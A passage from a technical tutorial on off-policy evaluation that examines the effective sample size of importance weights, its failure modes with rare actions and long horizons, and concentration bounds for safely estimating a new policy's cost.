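With $c = 1.1$, the second moment is about 117 after 50 steps and 13,800 after 100, even though the two policies are rather similar. A factor of 1.1 arises when the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the target policy chooses one of them 66% of the time, or when the mean of a normally distributed dose shifts by 0.31 standard deviations. Each ratio has expectation 1, so its expected square is at least 1, and extra steps can never reduce $d_2$.

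The table shows what remains of 2,000 episodes in each of these cases.

| Difference between the policies | $d_2$ | Population effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions, 0.8 and 0.2 against 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.56 | 1,280 |
| Normal doses, means differ by 1 | 2.72 | 736 |
| Normal doses, means differ by 2 | 54.6 | 37 |
| Normal doses, means differ by 3 | 8,103 | 0.25 |
| Factor of 1.1 per step, 3 steps | 1.33 | 1,503 |
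| Factor of 1.1 per step, 50 steps | 117 | 17 |
| Factor of 1.1 per step, 100 steps | 13,781 | 0.15 |

For a day with three insulin doses, the weights reduce the effective sample size by only a quarter. The reduction can be much larger for language models, because every token is a decision. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes how small shifts in the per-token probabilities make the weights of whole answers heavy-tailed, so that a few answers may dominate a training update. Researchers call this problem the curse of the horizon. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, even a factor of 1.01 per token gives a $d_2$ of about 21,000.

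### Ways to slow the growth

A later action cannot change an earlier reward. If the log records the reward $r_t$ of each step, the user can therefore weight it by the ratios up to that step and leave out the rest:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\prod_{k=1}^{t}\rho_{i,k}\right) r_{i,t}.$$

Per-decision weights multiply each reward $r_t$ by only the ratios up to step $t$. The estimate remains unbiased because the omitted ratios have expectation 1 given everything up to $r_t$. If each step multiplies the weight's second moment by 1.1, the second moment is 2.6 for the tenth reward and 117 for the fiftieth. The method requires a total that splits into separately recorded steps, and it helps least when the harm comes late. A cost that the log records only at the end of the episode still needs the product of all the ratios.

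State-distribution ratios avoid the product of per-step ratios. The user weights each step by how often the target policy visits the current situation, relative to how often the behaviour policy does, times the ratio for the one action taken there. The second moment of this weight need not grow with $T$, although it can still be large if the two policies lead to very different situations. Unlike whole-episode weights, this method assumes that the recorded situation contains everything that affects what happens next. The user must also estimate the ratio of visit frequencies, because the log doesn't show how often the target policy would visit each situation, and an error in that estimate biases the result.

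Doubly robust estimators keep the weights and reduce the size of what they multiply. For a single decision, let $\hat g(x, a)$ be a model's prediction of the outcome, and let $\hat g_\pi(x)$ be the average of that prediction over the target policy's actions. The estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat g_\pi(x_i) + W_i\big(G_i - \hat g(x_i, a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The weighted term cancels the model's error on average, however bad the model is, provided that the log contains the true behaviour probabilities, the support condition holds, and the user fitted the model on other data. A good model makes the term small. Cutting the typical prediction error to a fifth of the outcome's spread reduces the term's variance about 25-fold. That reduction offsets much of a $d_2$ of 117 but hardly any of a $d_2$ of 13,800. For longer episodes, the same correction applies at each step.

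An estimator is called doubly robust because, when the behaviour probabilities are unknown and must also be estimated, it converges to the right value if either the outcome model or the probability model is correct. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated the case where both models are slightly wrong. They estimated a population mean of 210 from samples of 1,000 in which about half the outcomes were missing. The root-mean-square error was 1.7 for the outcome model alone, 12 for weighting alone, and 157 for a standard doubly robust estimator that combined the two. They attribute such erratic results to occasional enormous weights, which the outcome model does not remove.

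### The approximations behind the formula

An exact effective sample size would be the number of episodes one would have to run under the target policy to match the precision of the weighted estimate. Elvira and colleagues write it as

$$n \times \frac{\text{variance of a plain average of } n \text{ target-policy episodes}}{\text{variance of the self-normalised estimate}}.$$

This quantity depends on the outcome being estimated, so weights that are adequate for estimating return can be useless for estimating cost. It also requires variances that nobody knows before the evaluation is over. The familiar formula replaces these variances through a series of approximations, which Elvira and colleagues examine one at a time.

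The definition above compares only variances, but the self-normalised estimate is also biased. Its squared bias shrinks like $1/n^2$ and its variance like $1/n$, so ignoring the bias matters little in a long log. In a short log, the formula can give a large effective sample size even when the bias is large.

The derivation also assumes that all episodes are independent draws from one behaviour policy, but users often apply the formula to data pooled from several sources. In one of the simulations by Elvira and colleagues, three distributions together matched the target exactly, and each supplied the same number of draws. The formula gave a value about seven times too low because it does not account for the precision gained by taking equal numbers of draws from each distribution.

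Next comes the variance of a ratio, since the self-normalised estimate is one sum divided by another. A Taylor expansion gives

$$\text{Var}(\tilde J) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_b\big[W^2 (G - J)^2\big] = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[W (G - J)^2\big],$$

where $J$ is the true value for the target policy. So far the outcome is still present. A further approximation removes it by replacing the expectation of the product with the product of the expectations. The expectation of $W$ under the target policy is $d_2$, so the variance becomes $d_2 \text{Var}_\pi(G)/n$, the outcome's variance cancels in the ratio, and $n/d_2$ is left. What this step discards is the covariance, under the target policy, between the weight and the squared distance of the outcome from its mean. Kong and two co-authors conceded in 1994 that nothing guarantees that this term is negligible.

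For costs, the discarded term may well not be small. Suppose the behaviour policy takes a risky action once in 100 decisions and the target policy takes it once in 10. Every risky action costs 1 and everything else costs 0. The weights are 10 and 0.91, and $d_2$ is 1.82, so 2,000 decisions have a population effective sample size of 1,100. However, the large weights fall on exactly the decisions that incur the cost. Keeping the discarded term gives an effective sample size of 220 and a standard error of 0.020, compared with the 0.009 implied by the formula. If harm occurred at the same 10% rate but depended on something unrelated to the action, an effective sample size of 1,100 would be right.

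The last step estimates $d_2$ from the log. Elvira and colleagues object that the derivation first assumes the weights have expectation 1 and later drops this assumption for convenience. In off-policy evaluation this problem is minor, and less serious than the discarded covariance, because the expectation is 1 if the log records the behaviour probabilities correctly and the support condition holds.

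The formula always gives a value between 1 and $n$, but the exact effective sample size can fall outside that range. It is 0 when the variance of the estimate is infinite, and it exceeds $n$ when the weighted data are more informative than a run of the target policy, as they sometimes are. Elvira and colleagues tested the formula by estimating the mean of a standard normal distribution from draws of other normals. When the draws came from a shifted distribution, the formula's value was too high in every case, and the error grew with the shift. When they came from a wider distribution, the exact value exceeded $n$ over much of the range, while the formula gave a value below $n$. A low value from the formula therefore does not prove that the estimate is poor, contrary to a common belief.

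The formula also uses only the episodes' weights, so copying every record in a log ten times multiplies the observed effective sample size by ten without adding any information.

In one of their examples, the two policies are identical, so every weight is 1 and both the formula and the exact definition give an effective sample size of $n$. The relative error in estimating the probability of a rare event still grows without limit as the event gets rarer. This points to a limit of the concept rather than of the approximations, because an effective sample size compares the log with a run of the target policy, and that run may itself be too short. For a harm that occurs once in 5,000 episodes, the standard error from 2,000 unweighted episodes is 1.6 times the probability being estimated.

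Elvira and colleagues suggest putting the outcome back by replacing each $w_i$ with

$$\frac{W_i |G_i|}{\sum_j W_j |G_j|},$$

a version that *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) credits to the statistician Art Owen. In the five-episode log, the observed value of 2.4 becomes 2.0 for return and 3.3 for cost. This version has a peculiarity of its own. If the user records safety, defined as 1 minus the cost, the 3.3 becomes 2.2, even though the self-normalised estimates of safety and cost have exactly the same error. It is best to treat it as a second diagnostic and not as a corrected sample size.

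### The tail of the weights

Since the formula can't detect an infinite variance, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2017) looks directly at the largest weights. From a log of $n$ episodes, the method takes the largest $3\sqrt{n}$ weights, or the largest fifth of the weights if that is fewer. For 2,000 episodes, it takes the largest 134. It then fits them with a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution. The shape parameter $k$ describes how slowly the tail thins out, and for positive $k$, only moments of order below $1/k$ are finite.

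The second moment is therefore finite if $k$ is below 1/2. Between 1/2 and 1 the weights have a finite mean but infinite variance, and at 1 or more the mean is infinite too. Vehtari and colleagues find importance sampling very stable when the estimated $k$ is below 1/3, but the error of the plain estimate increases considerably as $k$ approaches 1/2. Between 1/2 and about 0.7, Vehtari and colleagues still obtain useful estimates, but only after smoothing, which replaces the largest weights with values expected under the fitted distribution and introduces some bias. Above 0.7, convergence is impractically slow and the error estimates are unreliable, so their software issues a warning.

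Weights can have infinite variance even when the policies are ordinary. In one of their examples both distributions are exponential, yet in 100 simulations the running average of the raw weights still made large jumps after 100,000 draws. Each simulation would still have given a finite sum of squared weights and an effective sample size that looked adequate.

In many off-policy problems the exact weights cannot have infinite variance, because with finitely many situations, actions and steps, the support condition bounds them. An estimated $k$ above 0.7 then indicates that the log is too short to include weights near that bound, and that the next episode could easily outweigh the rest. Vehtari and colleagues also recommend estimating $k$ for the product of weight and outcome. For an outcome $G$ that can be zero, as a cost often is, they use $W\sqrt{1 + G^2}$ instead, so that heavily weighted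 episodes without harm still count.

### Use as a warning sign

Despite these objections, the observed effective sample size takes one line of code and needs no outcomes, and a very low value usually deserves attention. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) gives an example from intensive-care records of patients with sepsis. The researchers normally admitted a policy only if its effective sample size on validation data was at least 200. When they removed that requirement, the policies chosen by four comparison methods had effective sample sizes of about 21, 21, 9 and 1.3 on the test data. The policy with 1.3 had the highest estimated value, 96 out of 100, with a bootstrap interval from 57 to 100, so choosing by the estimate alone would have selected it. The researchers' own method chose a policy with an estimate of 88, an interval from 85 to 90 and an effective sample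 size of 528.

*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) tested different minimum cut-offs for the ratio of effective to actual sample size in synthetic problems. Low cut-offs removed nothing, higher ones began to remove bad policies, and still higher ones removed good policies too. The cut-off was seldom necessary for target policies close to the behaviour policy. The best cut-off depended on the problem, so the results give little support to a universal one.

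A high effective sample size is weaker evidence that an estimate is reliable than a low one is that it is unreliable. Hofstede (2026), in *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively*, adapts the measure to causal inference and finds that even this version cannot detect severe violations of positivity, the field's name for the support condition. A user should at least also check that the average raw weight is close to 1.

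*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluates a learned policy for prescribing drugs against blood clots to stroke patients, using data on 44,894 patients from a Korean registry. Each episode had only two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, with six possible treatments. The effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients, and the largest weight was $9.8 \times 10^{14}$. Rhee attributes this mainly to anticoagulants without a statin, which physicians prescribed to 2.5% of patients and which the learned policy recommended far more often to patients with atrial fibrillation. For a policy learned with a different reward, the effective sample size was 2.5% of the patients.

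The physicians' treatment probabilities were probably estimated wrongly, so the mismatch between the policies is unlikely to be the whole explanation. For two decisions to produce a weight of $9.8 \times 10^{14}$, the estimated probabilities of the treatments actually given must have been around 3 in 100 million per decision, if the two were similar. No registry of this size can support such an estimate. If the reported figures describe the same weights, an effective sample size of 93.6 also means that no patient accounts for more than $1/\sqrt{93.6}$, or about 10%, of the total weight. The total is then at least $9.5 \times 10^{15}$, and the average weight at least 200 billion, whereas correct weights would average about 1. The effective sample size of 93.6 may therefore reflect errors in the estimated probabilities as much as a shortage of relevant patients.

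Rhee compares the 0.21% with a commonly recommended minimum of 10% and cites Kang and Schafer for it. Their article contains no such minimum and does not use an effective sample size. Kang and Schafer warn only in general terms that a few enormous weights can make an estimate erratic, and that a good analyst would not use simple weighting when the weights are too extreme.

The rule is also questionable on its merits, because precision depends on the effective number of episodes, not the fraction retained. Ten per cent of 100 episodes is 10, and ten per cent of 44,894 is about 4,500. Even if the fixed-weight bound applied, the margins at $\delta = 0.05$ would be 0.39 and 0.018 respectively. A minimum effective number of episodes, such as the 200 in the sepsis study, is easier to defend, and the user can set it to give the precision the decision requires.

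In the stroke study, the effective sample size of 93.6 patients is enough on its own to rule out weighting. The disability score runs from 0 to 6 and has a standard deviation of 1.7, or about 0.28 after division by 6. The standard error would therefore be about 0.03, roughly four times the improvement of 0.0069 that Rhee initially found with a model-based method. When Rhee adjusted the reward for how ill the patients had been on admission, that improvement fell to 0.0025, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

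## Checking whether the fixed-weight bound applies to importance weights

Putting the stroke study's effective sample size of 93.6 into the Hoeffding formula gives a margin of 0.13 at $\delta = 0.05$. The same calculation with importance weights does not generally give a valid margin, and the true cost can exceed the resulting bound far more often than $\delta$ allows.

### Where the proof breaks down

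Hoeffding's proof treats the weights as constants, but normalised importance weights are random and all share the denominator $\sum_j W_j$. In the five-episode log, the third episode has a normalised weight of 0.286. If the fifth episode's raw weight had been 0.25 instead of 4, the third episode's normalised weight would have been 0.615, even with the third episode unchanged. The terms $w_i G_i$ are therefore dependent, and the expectation of their product no longer equals the product of their expectations. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, note that the observed effective sample size is random and so gives no easy finite-sample bound, and they prove a valid bound for the self-normalised estimator by a different method.

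The ordinary estimator has no shared denominator, so its terms $W_i G_i / n$ are independent, and their sum has the right expectation. But Hoeffding's inequality requires the range of $W_i G_i$, which depends on the largest possible weight, not on the weights in the log. Szepesvári (2020), in lecture slides with the same title, lists both obstacles: the weights may have no upper limit, and a self-normalised estimate is not a sum of independent terms.

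A more serious problem is that the weight and the outcome depend on the same actions. The proof still worked when we fixed weights based on patients' ages, but fixing importance weights changes the distribution of the outcomes. In the earlier example, the behaviour policy takes a risky action once in 100 decisions and the target policy once in 10. A weight of 10 means the decision was risky and had a cost of 1, and a weight of 0.91 means it had a cost of 0, so once the weights are fixed, the outcomes are no longer random.

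Finally, the sum of squared weights includes only logged episodes. If the behaviour policy rarely takes an action, the log may not contain it, and the action then adds nothing to the sum, even if the target policy would take it often.

### A rare action that never enters the log

Suppose the behaviour policy takes action A with probability 0.001 and action B otherwise, while the target policy takes each with probability 0.5. A always costs 1 and B always costs 0, so the target policy's expected cost is 0.5. The support condition holds. The log contains 1,000 decisions.

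The weight of A is 0.5/0.001 = 500, and the weight of B is 0.5/0.999, or about 0.5005. The probability that the log contains no A is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.368.$$

In such a log every raw weight is 0.5005, so every normalised weight is 1/1,000. The observed effective sample size is 1,000, the highest possible value. The estimated cost is 0 and the margin is $\sqrt{\ln 20/2{,}000}$, or 0.039. A user with a budget of 0.25 would therefore accept a policy that causes harm in half of all decisions.

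The second moment of the weights shows how little the log can support:

$$d_2 = 0.001 \times 500^2 + 0.999 \times 0.5005^2 \approx 250.$$

The population effective sample size is therefore about 4. The next table gives the result for each number of As the log might contain.

| As in the log | Probability | Observed effective sample size | Estimated cost | Margin | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
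| 0 | 0.368 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 5.3 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 1.28 |

The supposed 95% bound fails in 37% of logs. In every log that contains an A, the bound is above 1 and rules nothing out, so it is informative only in logs where it fails. The estimate is also biased, averaging about 0.37 over all logs instead of 0.5.

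Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give almost the same example. They sample uniformly from $N$ points, and their target distribution puts just over half its probability on one of them. With $N = 1{,}000$, that point has a weight of 500.5 and the others have weights of 0.5. The example shows a limitation of their own diagnostic, the expected share of the largest weight in the total. That share can be small even when the sample is still far too small to be likely to include the high-weight point.

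Chatterjee and Diaconis also test the estimated variance, another common diagnostic, on the number of heads in 100 coin flips, drawing from a fair coin and reweighting to one that lands heads 70% of the time. The weights are the same as for a 100-step episode in which the behaviour policy chooses evenly between two actions and the target policy chooses one of them 70% of the time. They estimated the average weight, whose true value is 1, from up to a million draws. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small throughout and was a misleading guide to the actual error. They conclude that a small estimated variance is necessary for an accurate estimate but not sufficient. They leave open whether their general theorem on this point extends to self-normalised diagnostics, but the rare-action example shows that such a diagnostic can fail in the same way.

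This can happen even if the log contains many harmful events. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes samples that include many instances of a rare event, all with moderate weights. The sample variance then looks reliable, but the estimate may be much too low.

Longer logs reduce the chance of missing A, which falls just below 5% at 3,000 decisions, but they don't make the formula valid in general. With fixed weights, an outcome between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1/2, so the 95% margin is at least 2.4 standard errors. With importance weights, the heavily weighted outcomes can all lie nearly a full unit from the true value, and the margin can be as small as 1.2 standard errors. For example, if the behaviour policy takes A once in 10,000 decisions and the target policy takes it once in 10, with the same costs as before, the margin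 settles at about 1.4 standard errors as the log grows. The bound then fails in about 9% of logs instead of 5%.

### The average raw weight as a check

The one warning in the log without any As is that its raw weights average 0.5, although their expectation is 1. Normalising hides this shortfall, because dividing equal weights by their sum makes each one 1/1,000, whatever its original size.

*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) proves the corresponding facts for neural samplers, which are networks trained to draw from a given distribution. If a sampler reproduces part of the distribution perfectly and never visits the rest, its weights are all equal, so its effective sample size is as high as possible, however much it misses. In a 16-dimensional test, the effective sample size was about 0.99 of the number of draws while the sampler missed 87% of the distribution. Samplers that Xu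 trained gave less extreme results, with ratios of 0.91 to 0.97 while missing 78–87%.

The average raw weight reveals this kind of loss, since its expectation is the total multiplied by the fraction that the sampler covers. Xu's samplers work with distributions whose total is unknown, so the check needs a separate estimate of the total. In off-policy evaluation the total is 1, so no estimate is needed. A log that happens to miss some actions behaves much like a log from a policy that never takes them, so the shortfall of 0.5 is a good estimate of the probability that the target policy puts on A.

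Smaller shortfalls are hard to distinguish from chance. If the weights vary as much as they did for normal doses one standard deviation apart, the average of 2,000 weights has a standard error of 0.029. A missing action that the target policy takes 5% of the time lowers the average by 0.05, or 1.7 standard errors. If that action always costs 1, it adds 0.05 to the expected cost, which is more than the fixed-weight margin of 0.045. Even an average close to 1 doesn't show that the bound holds. In the rare-action example, a log with exactly one A has an average weight of 1, but the population effective sample size is still 4.

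Processing the weights can also remove the warning sign of a low effective sample size. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to rank five language-model policies using logged answers to 4,961 prompts. The raw weights gave effective sample sizes below 1% of the log. Smoothing the weights raised this above 80%, but the weighted estimates put pairs of policies in the right order only 47% of the time. Scoring new answers generated by each policy gave the right order 94% of the time. Smoothing makes the weights more equal without adding any answers to the log. Setting every weight to 1 would make the effective sample size equal to the size of the log, but the result would estimate the behaviour policy's value instead of the target policy's.

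Landesberg and Narayan blame poor coverage, since only 19–49% of the logged answers fell in the region that contains 90% of the target policy's answers. Poor coverage is probably only part of the explanation, because coverage this low contributes a factor of at most about 2 to their lower bound on the standard error. The bound also has a factor for mismatch within the region. The recorded probabilities were unreliable too. A copy of the logging policy should have had weights of exactly 1, but its raw effective sample size was 26% of the log.

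### What the formula still covers

In a one-step problem, the fixed-weight bound does hold for part of the error. Let $\mu(x, a)$ be the expected cost of action $a$ in context $x$. The shortfall of the estimate splits into two parts:

$$J_C(\pi) - \sum_i w_i G_i = \underbrace{J_C(\pi) - \sum_i w_i\, \mu(x_i, a_i)}_{\text{gap}} + \underbrace{\sum_i w_i \big(\mu(x_i, a_i) - G_i\big)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

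Given the logged contexts and actions, the weights are constants. The outcomes are still independent, and each has mean $\mu(x_i, a_i)$. Hoeffding's proof therefore applies to the noise, which exceeds the margin with probability at most $\delta$. It does not bound the gap. In the log without any As, the noise is zero because B always costs 0, so the gap is the entire error of 0.5.

Suppose instead that A causes harm 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. If the log contains no As, the estimate will be near 0.10 and the upper bound near 0.14. That is a good bound on the expected cost of B, but the target policy's expected cost is 0.50.

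*Balanced Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Kallus, 2017) derives a similar split for any weights computed from contexts and actions. It measures the gap from the target policy's average over the logged contexts, which leaves out the difference between those contexts and the population they came from. Given the log's contexts and actions, the mean squared error is the squared gap plus the variance due to noise in the outcomes. If every outcome has the same noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance term is $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$, so the sum of squared weights measures only the effect of noise and not the size of the gap.

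Kallus uses the split to choose better weights, by minimising the largest possible gap and the noise together. This requires an assumption about how smoothly expected cost varies with context. In a simulated example, these weights gave a root-mean-square error of 0.28, compared with 0.52 for self-normalised importance weights computed from the true behaviour probabilities. About two thirds of the remaining squared error came from bias, which a margin based on the sum of squares would not cover. The method also cannot compensate for an action missing from the log, because it treats the expected cost of each action as a separate function.

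Some one-step problems have no noise. If a language model's whole answer counts as one action and a fixed cost model scores it, the prompt and the answer determine the cost exactly. The formula then covers none of the error, which is entirely in the gap.

The same is true of a longer episode whose states and actions determine its outcome. For example, if a day of insulin treatment has a cost of 1 whenever recorded blood glucose falls below a threshold, the day's record determines its cost, and the only uncertainty is which states and actions occur. Fixing only the actions doesn't restore the bound, because later actions respond to earlier states. A very small dose before dinner suggests that the patient's glucose was already low, so the doses contain information about the cost.

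### Weights computed from the outcomes

Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a policy on logged data while trying to keep its cost within a limit. Some of its methods give more weight to episodes that turned out well. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, tested this with the weights

$$w(\tau) \propto \exp\big(\alpha_1 R(\tau)^2 + \alpha_2 (C(\tau) - \kappa)^2\big),$$

where $R(\tau)$ and $C(\tau)$ are the return and cost of the episode and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. They set both coefficients to 1. As printed, the formula gives more weight to an episode the further its cost lies from the limit, even when the cost is far too high, so it may contain a sign error. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a function that rises with return and falls with cost.

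Both groups use these weights to train policies, not to estimate the policies' cost. A user could still compute a weighted average cost from them, with a sum of squared weights and a margin, but that average need not be the expected cost of any policy. Importance weights depend only on the probabilities of the actions, because the environment's probabilities cancel. Weights based on outcomes also favour episodes that went well by chance, which no policy can control.

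Suppose an environment has only one action, which incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.3 in each episode and no cost otherwise. Every policy then has an expected cost of 0.30. A log of 2,000 episodes contains 600 costly ones, and the user gives each costly episode a weight of 0.1 and every other episode a weight of 1. The weighted average cost is 60/1,460, or 0.041. The effective sample size is 1,516 and the margin is 0.031, so the upper bound is 0.072, far below every policy's expected cost.

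If the environment is deterministic, the actions determine the outcome, so favouring good outcomes amounts to favouring certain actions, and the reweighted log corresponds to some policy. Bai and colleagues rely on a related condition to analyse policies that receive a target return and cost as inputs. Their bound on the mismatch between target and result is proportional to $\varepsilon(1/\alpha + 2)H^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a step departs from deterministic behaviour, $\alpha$ is the minimum probability that a logged episode matches the target, and $H$ is the number of steps. As printed, the inequality for cost limits only how far the actual cost can fall below its target, whereas a safety guarantee would need to limit how far it can rise above the target.

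The fixed-weight proof fails for these weights even in a deterministic environment, for the same reason it failed when the user deleted costly episodes.

Reweighting also cannot supply missing episodes. Yao and colleagues found that it worked when the data covered the full range of returns and costs, but not on a "tempting" dataset, which had high returns and few safe episodes. They instead generated new episodes with a diffusion model and labelled them with learned models of reward and cost. When they ran policies trained on those episodes, average costs were within the limit in all six simulated tasks. A bound computed from the generated episodes would apply only to cost as the learned model predicts it, and that model may be wrong about the environment.

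Outcome-based weights are therefore reasonable for training a policy. To evaluate the policy, the user should compute importance weights from its action probabilities and apply them to episodes not used in training.

### A checklist

1. Did the outcomes influence the weights, including through deleted episodes? If so, the weighted average may not estimate any policy's cost. Use the weights only for training, and evaluate the resulting policy on fresh episodes.
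2. Do the weights depend only on choices made in advance or facts recorded before the first decision? If so, the fixed-weight bound applies to the behaviour policy's weighted average cost.
3. Do the weights depend on the logged actions? If so, the fixed-weight formula gives no general bound on the target policy's cost. In a one-step problem it covers the noise in the outcomes, and where the states and actions determine the outcome it covers nothing.
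4. For importance weights, how large could a weight be, and what is $d_2$? Work these out from the two policies where possible, since the log may not contain the actions that matter.
5. Is the average raw weight close to 1? If not, look for missing actions or wrongly recorded probabilities. If it is, a valid bound is still necessary.

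## Bounding the estimates with the largest possible weight or with truncated weights

Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid bound for importance-weighted data when applied to the product of weight and outcome, with the largest possible product as the range. In long episodes, this maximum is so large that the bound doesn't exclude any possible average outcome. Researchers have therefore looked for bounds that depend less on the maximum, or not at all. One practical method is to cap the weighted outcomes before averaging them.

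### Hoeffding's inequality for weight times outcome

Let $W_{\max}$ be the largest weight the two policies could produce, whether or not it appears in the log. The products $W_i G_i$ are independent, lie between 0 and $W_{\max}$, and have expectation $J(\pi)$ under the support condition. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi) \le \hat{J}(\pi) + W_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

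and subtracting the same margin gives a lower bound. The margin is $W_{\max}$ times the margin for equal fixed weights, or about $0.027\,W_{\max}$ for 2,000 episodes at $\delta = 0.05$.

In the earlier two-action example, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 against 0.5 and 0.5, $W_{\max}$ is 2.5 and the margin is 0.068, compared with about 0.034 from the fixed-weight formula for a typical log. The gap grows quickly with the number of decisions. Unless the user knows that the largest ratio cannot occur at every step, $W_{\max}$ is 15.6 and the margin is 0.43 for an episode of three such decisions, and they rise to 91 million and 2.5 million for an episode of 20.

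A single rare situation can have the same effect. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that gives a new treatment to one patient in five, except in a small high-risk group, where one in 1,000 gets it. When the data are used to estimate the outcome if everyone received the treatment, most treated patients have a weight of 5, but a treated high-risk patient has a weight of 1,000, so $W_{\max}$ is 1,000. With 2,000 patients, the Hoeffding margin is 27, compared with 0.14 if the largest possible weight were 5.

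For importance sampling in general, *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) distinguishes Hoeffding-type bounds, which depend on the largest possible weight, from Bernstein-type bounds, which depend on the second moment of the weights. Since the weights have expectation 1, their second moment $d_2$ is at most $W_{\max}$, whereas the squared Hoeffding margin grows with $W_{\max}^2$. In the rare-action example, $d_2$ is 250 and $W_{\max}^2$ is 250,000.

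If several behaviour policies produced the log, each episode has its own largest possible weight $W_i^{\max}$, and the margin becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2}\sum_i \left(\frac{W_i^{\max}}{n}\right)^2}.$$

This resembles the fixed-weight margin, but it uses the sum of squared largest possible weights instead of the sum of squared observed weights. The policies determine the largest possible weights, so they stay the same even if the log happens to contain only small weights.

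Extra data can make this bound worse. Suppose 1,000 episodes come from a policy with a largest weight of 2, and another 1,000 from a policy with a largest weight of 20. The first thousand give a margin of 0.077, and all 2,000 give 0.39. Averaging the products with constant weights proportional to $1/(W_i^{\max})^2$ brings the margin back to 0.077, but the second thousand episodes then contribute almost nothing.

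### The same bound for the self-normalised estimator

Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues (2022), in *BR-SNIS*, propose a resampling method that reduces the bias of the self-normalised estimator. In an appendix they also prove a bound for the ordinary version of that estimator. For outcomes between −1 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|\tilde{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \le 12\,W_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n\ln 2}}.$$

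The proof bounds the errors in the numerator and denominator separately, and handles logs whose average weight is less than half its expectation as a special case. The result covers the estimator's bias as well as its random variation, because it bounds the estimate's distance from the true value. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the constant 12 becomes 6. Even with the smaller constant, the margin is 0.77 for $W_{\max} = 2.5$ and 2,000 episodes.

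A direct argument gives a much narrower margin. Suppose the estimated cost is too low by at least $\varepsilon$. Multiplying through by the sum of the weights removes the shared denominator:

$$\tilde{J}_C \le J_C - \varepsilon \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_i W_i\,(C_i - J_C + \varepsilon) \le 0.$$

The terms of this sum are independent. Each has expectation $\varepsilon$, because $W_i C_i$ has expectation $J_C$ and $W_i$ has expectation 1. The bracketed factor varies over an interval of length 1 that includes zero, so each term has a range of length $W_{\max}$. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the probability by $\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2/W_{\max}^2)$, the same bound as for the ordinary estimator. In the example the margin is again 0.068. Normalising the weights therefore leaves the Hoeffding bound unchanged, including its dependence on $W_{\max}$.

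### Using more of the data: empirical Bernstein and Anderson

Bernstein's inequality is narrower than Hoeffding's but requires the true variance. Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil removed that requirement in 2009 with an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the sample variance $V$ of the products $W_i G_i$:

$$J(\pi) \ge \hat{J}(\pi) - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7\,W_{\max}\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

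Adding the two terms instead of subtracting them gives an upper bound. The logarithm contains $2/\delta$ because half of the failure probability $\delta$ covers the error in the sample variance.

As Thomas and colleagues point out, this bound divides the range by $n$, whereas Hoeffding's divides it by $\sqrt{n}$. Reducing the range term to 0.05 takes about $170\,W_{\max}$ episodes, while a Hoeffding margin of 0.05 takes about $600\,W_{\max}^2$. This is a great improvement when $W_{\max}$ is 15, but when $W_{\max}$ is a billion, the range term still requires about 170 billion episodes.

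A bound that T. W. Anderson published in 1969 avoids $W_{\max}$ altogether when the user wants a lower bound. It starts from the fact that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the observed proportion of values below any level differs from the true proportion by at most

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

at all levels at once. In the worst case for a return, a share $\beta$ of the probability that appears to belong to the largest values really belongs at zero. The lower bound is therefore the average of the products after replacing the largest share $\beta$ of them with zero. In a log of 2,000 episodes, these are the 61 largest.

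Thomas and colleagues look beyond Anderson's bound because it tends to be looser than empirical Bernstein for data without long tails, and because it requires identically distributed products, so a single behaviour policy must have produced the log. Costs add a further difficulty, since an upper bound has to move a share $\beta$ of the probability from the smallest values up to $W_{\max}$, which makes the bound depend on the largest weight again. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) grew partly out of a later attempt to improve Anderson's bound.

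### Capping the weighted returns

The truncation theorem of Thomas and colleagues combines the strengths of both bounds. It relies on a simple fact, that lowering the large values of a variable can only lower its mean. Choose a cap $c$ before looking at the data, and replace each weighted return by

$$Y_i = \min(W_i R_i,\; c).$$

The expectation of $Y_i$ is at most $J_R(\pi)$, so any lower bound on the mean of the capped values is also a lower bound on the expected return. Dividing $Y_i$ by $c$ puts it between 0 and 1, where the empirical Bernstein bound applies with a range of 1. Multiplying back by $c$ gives

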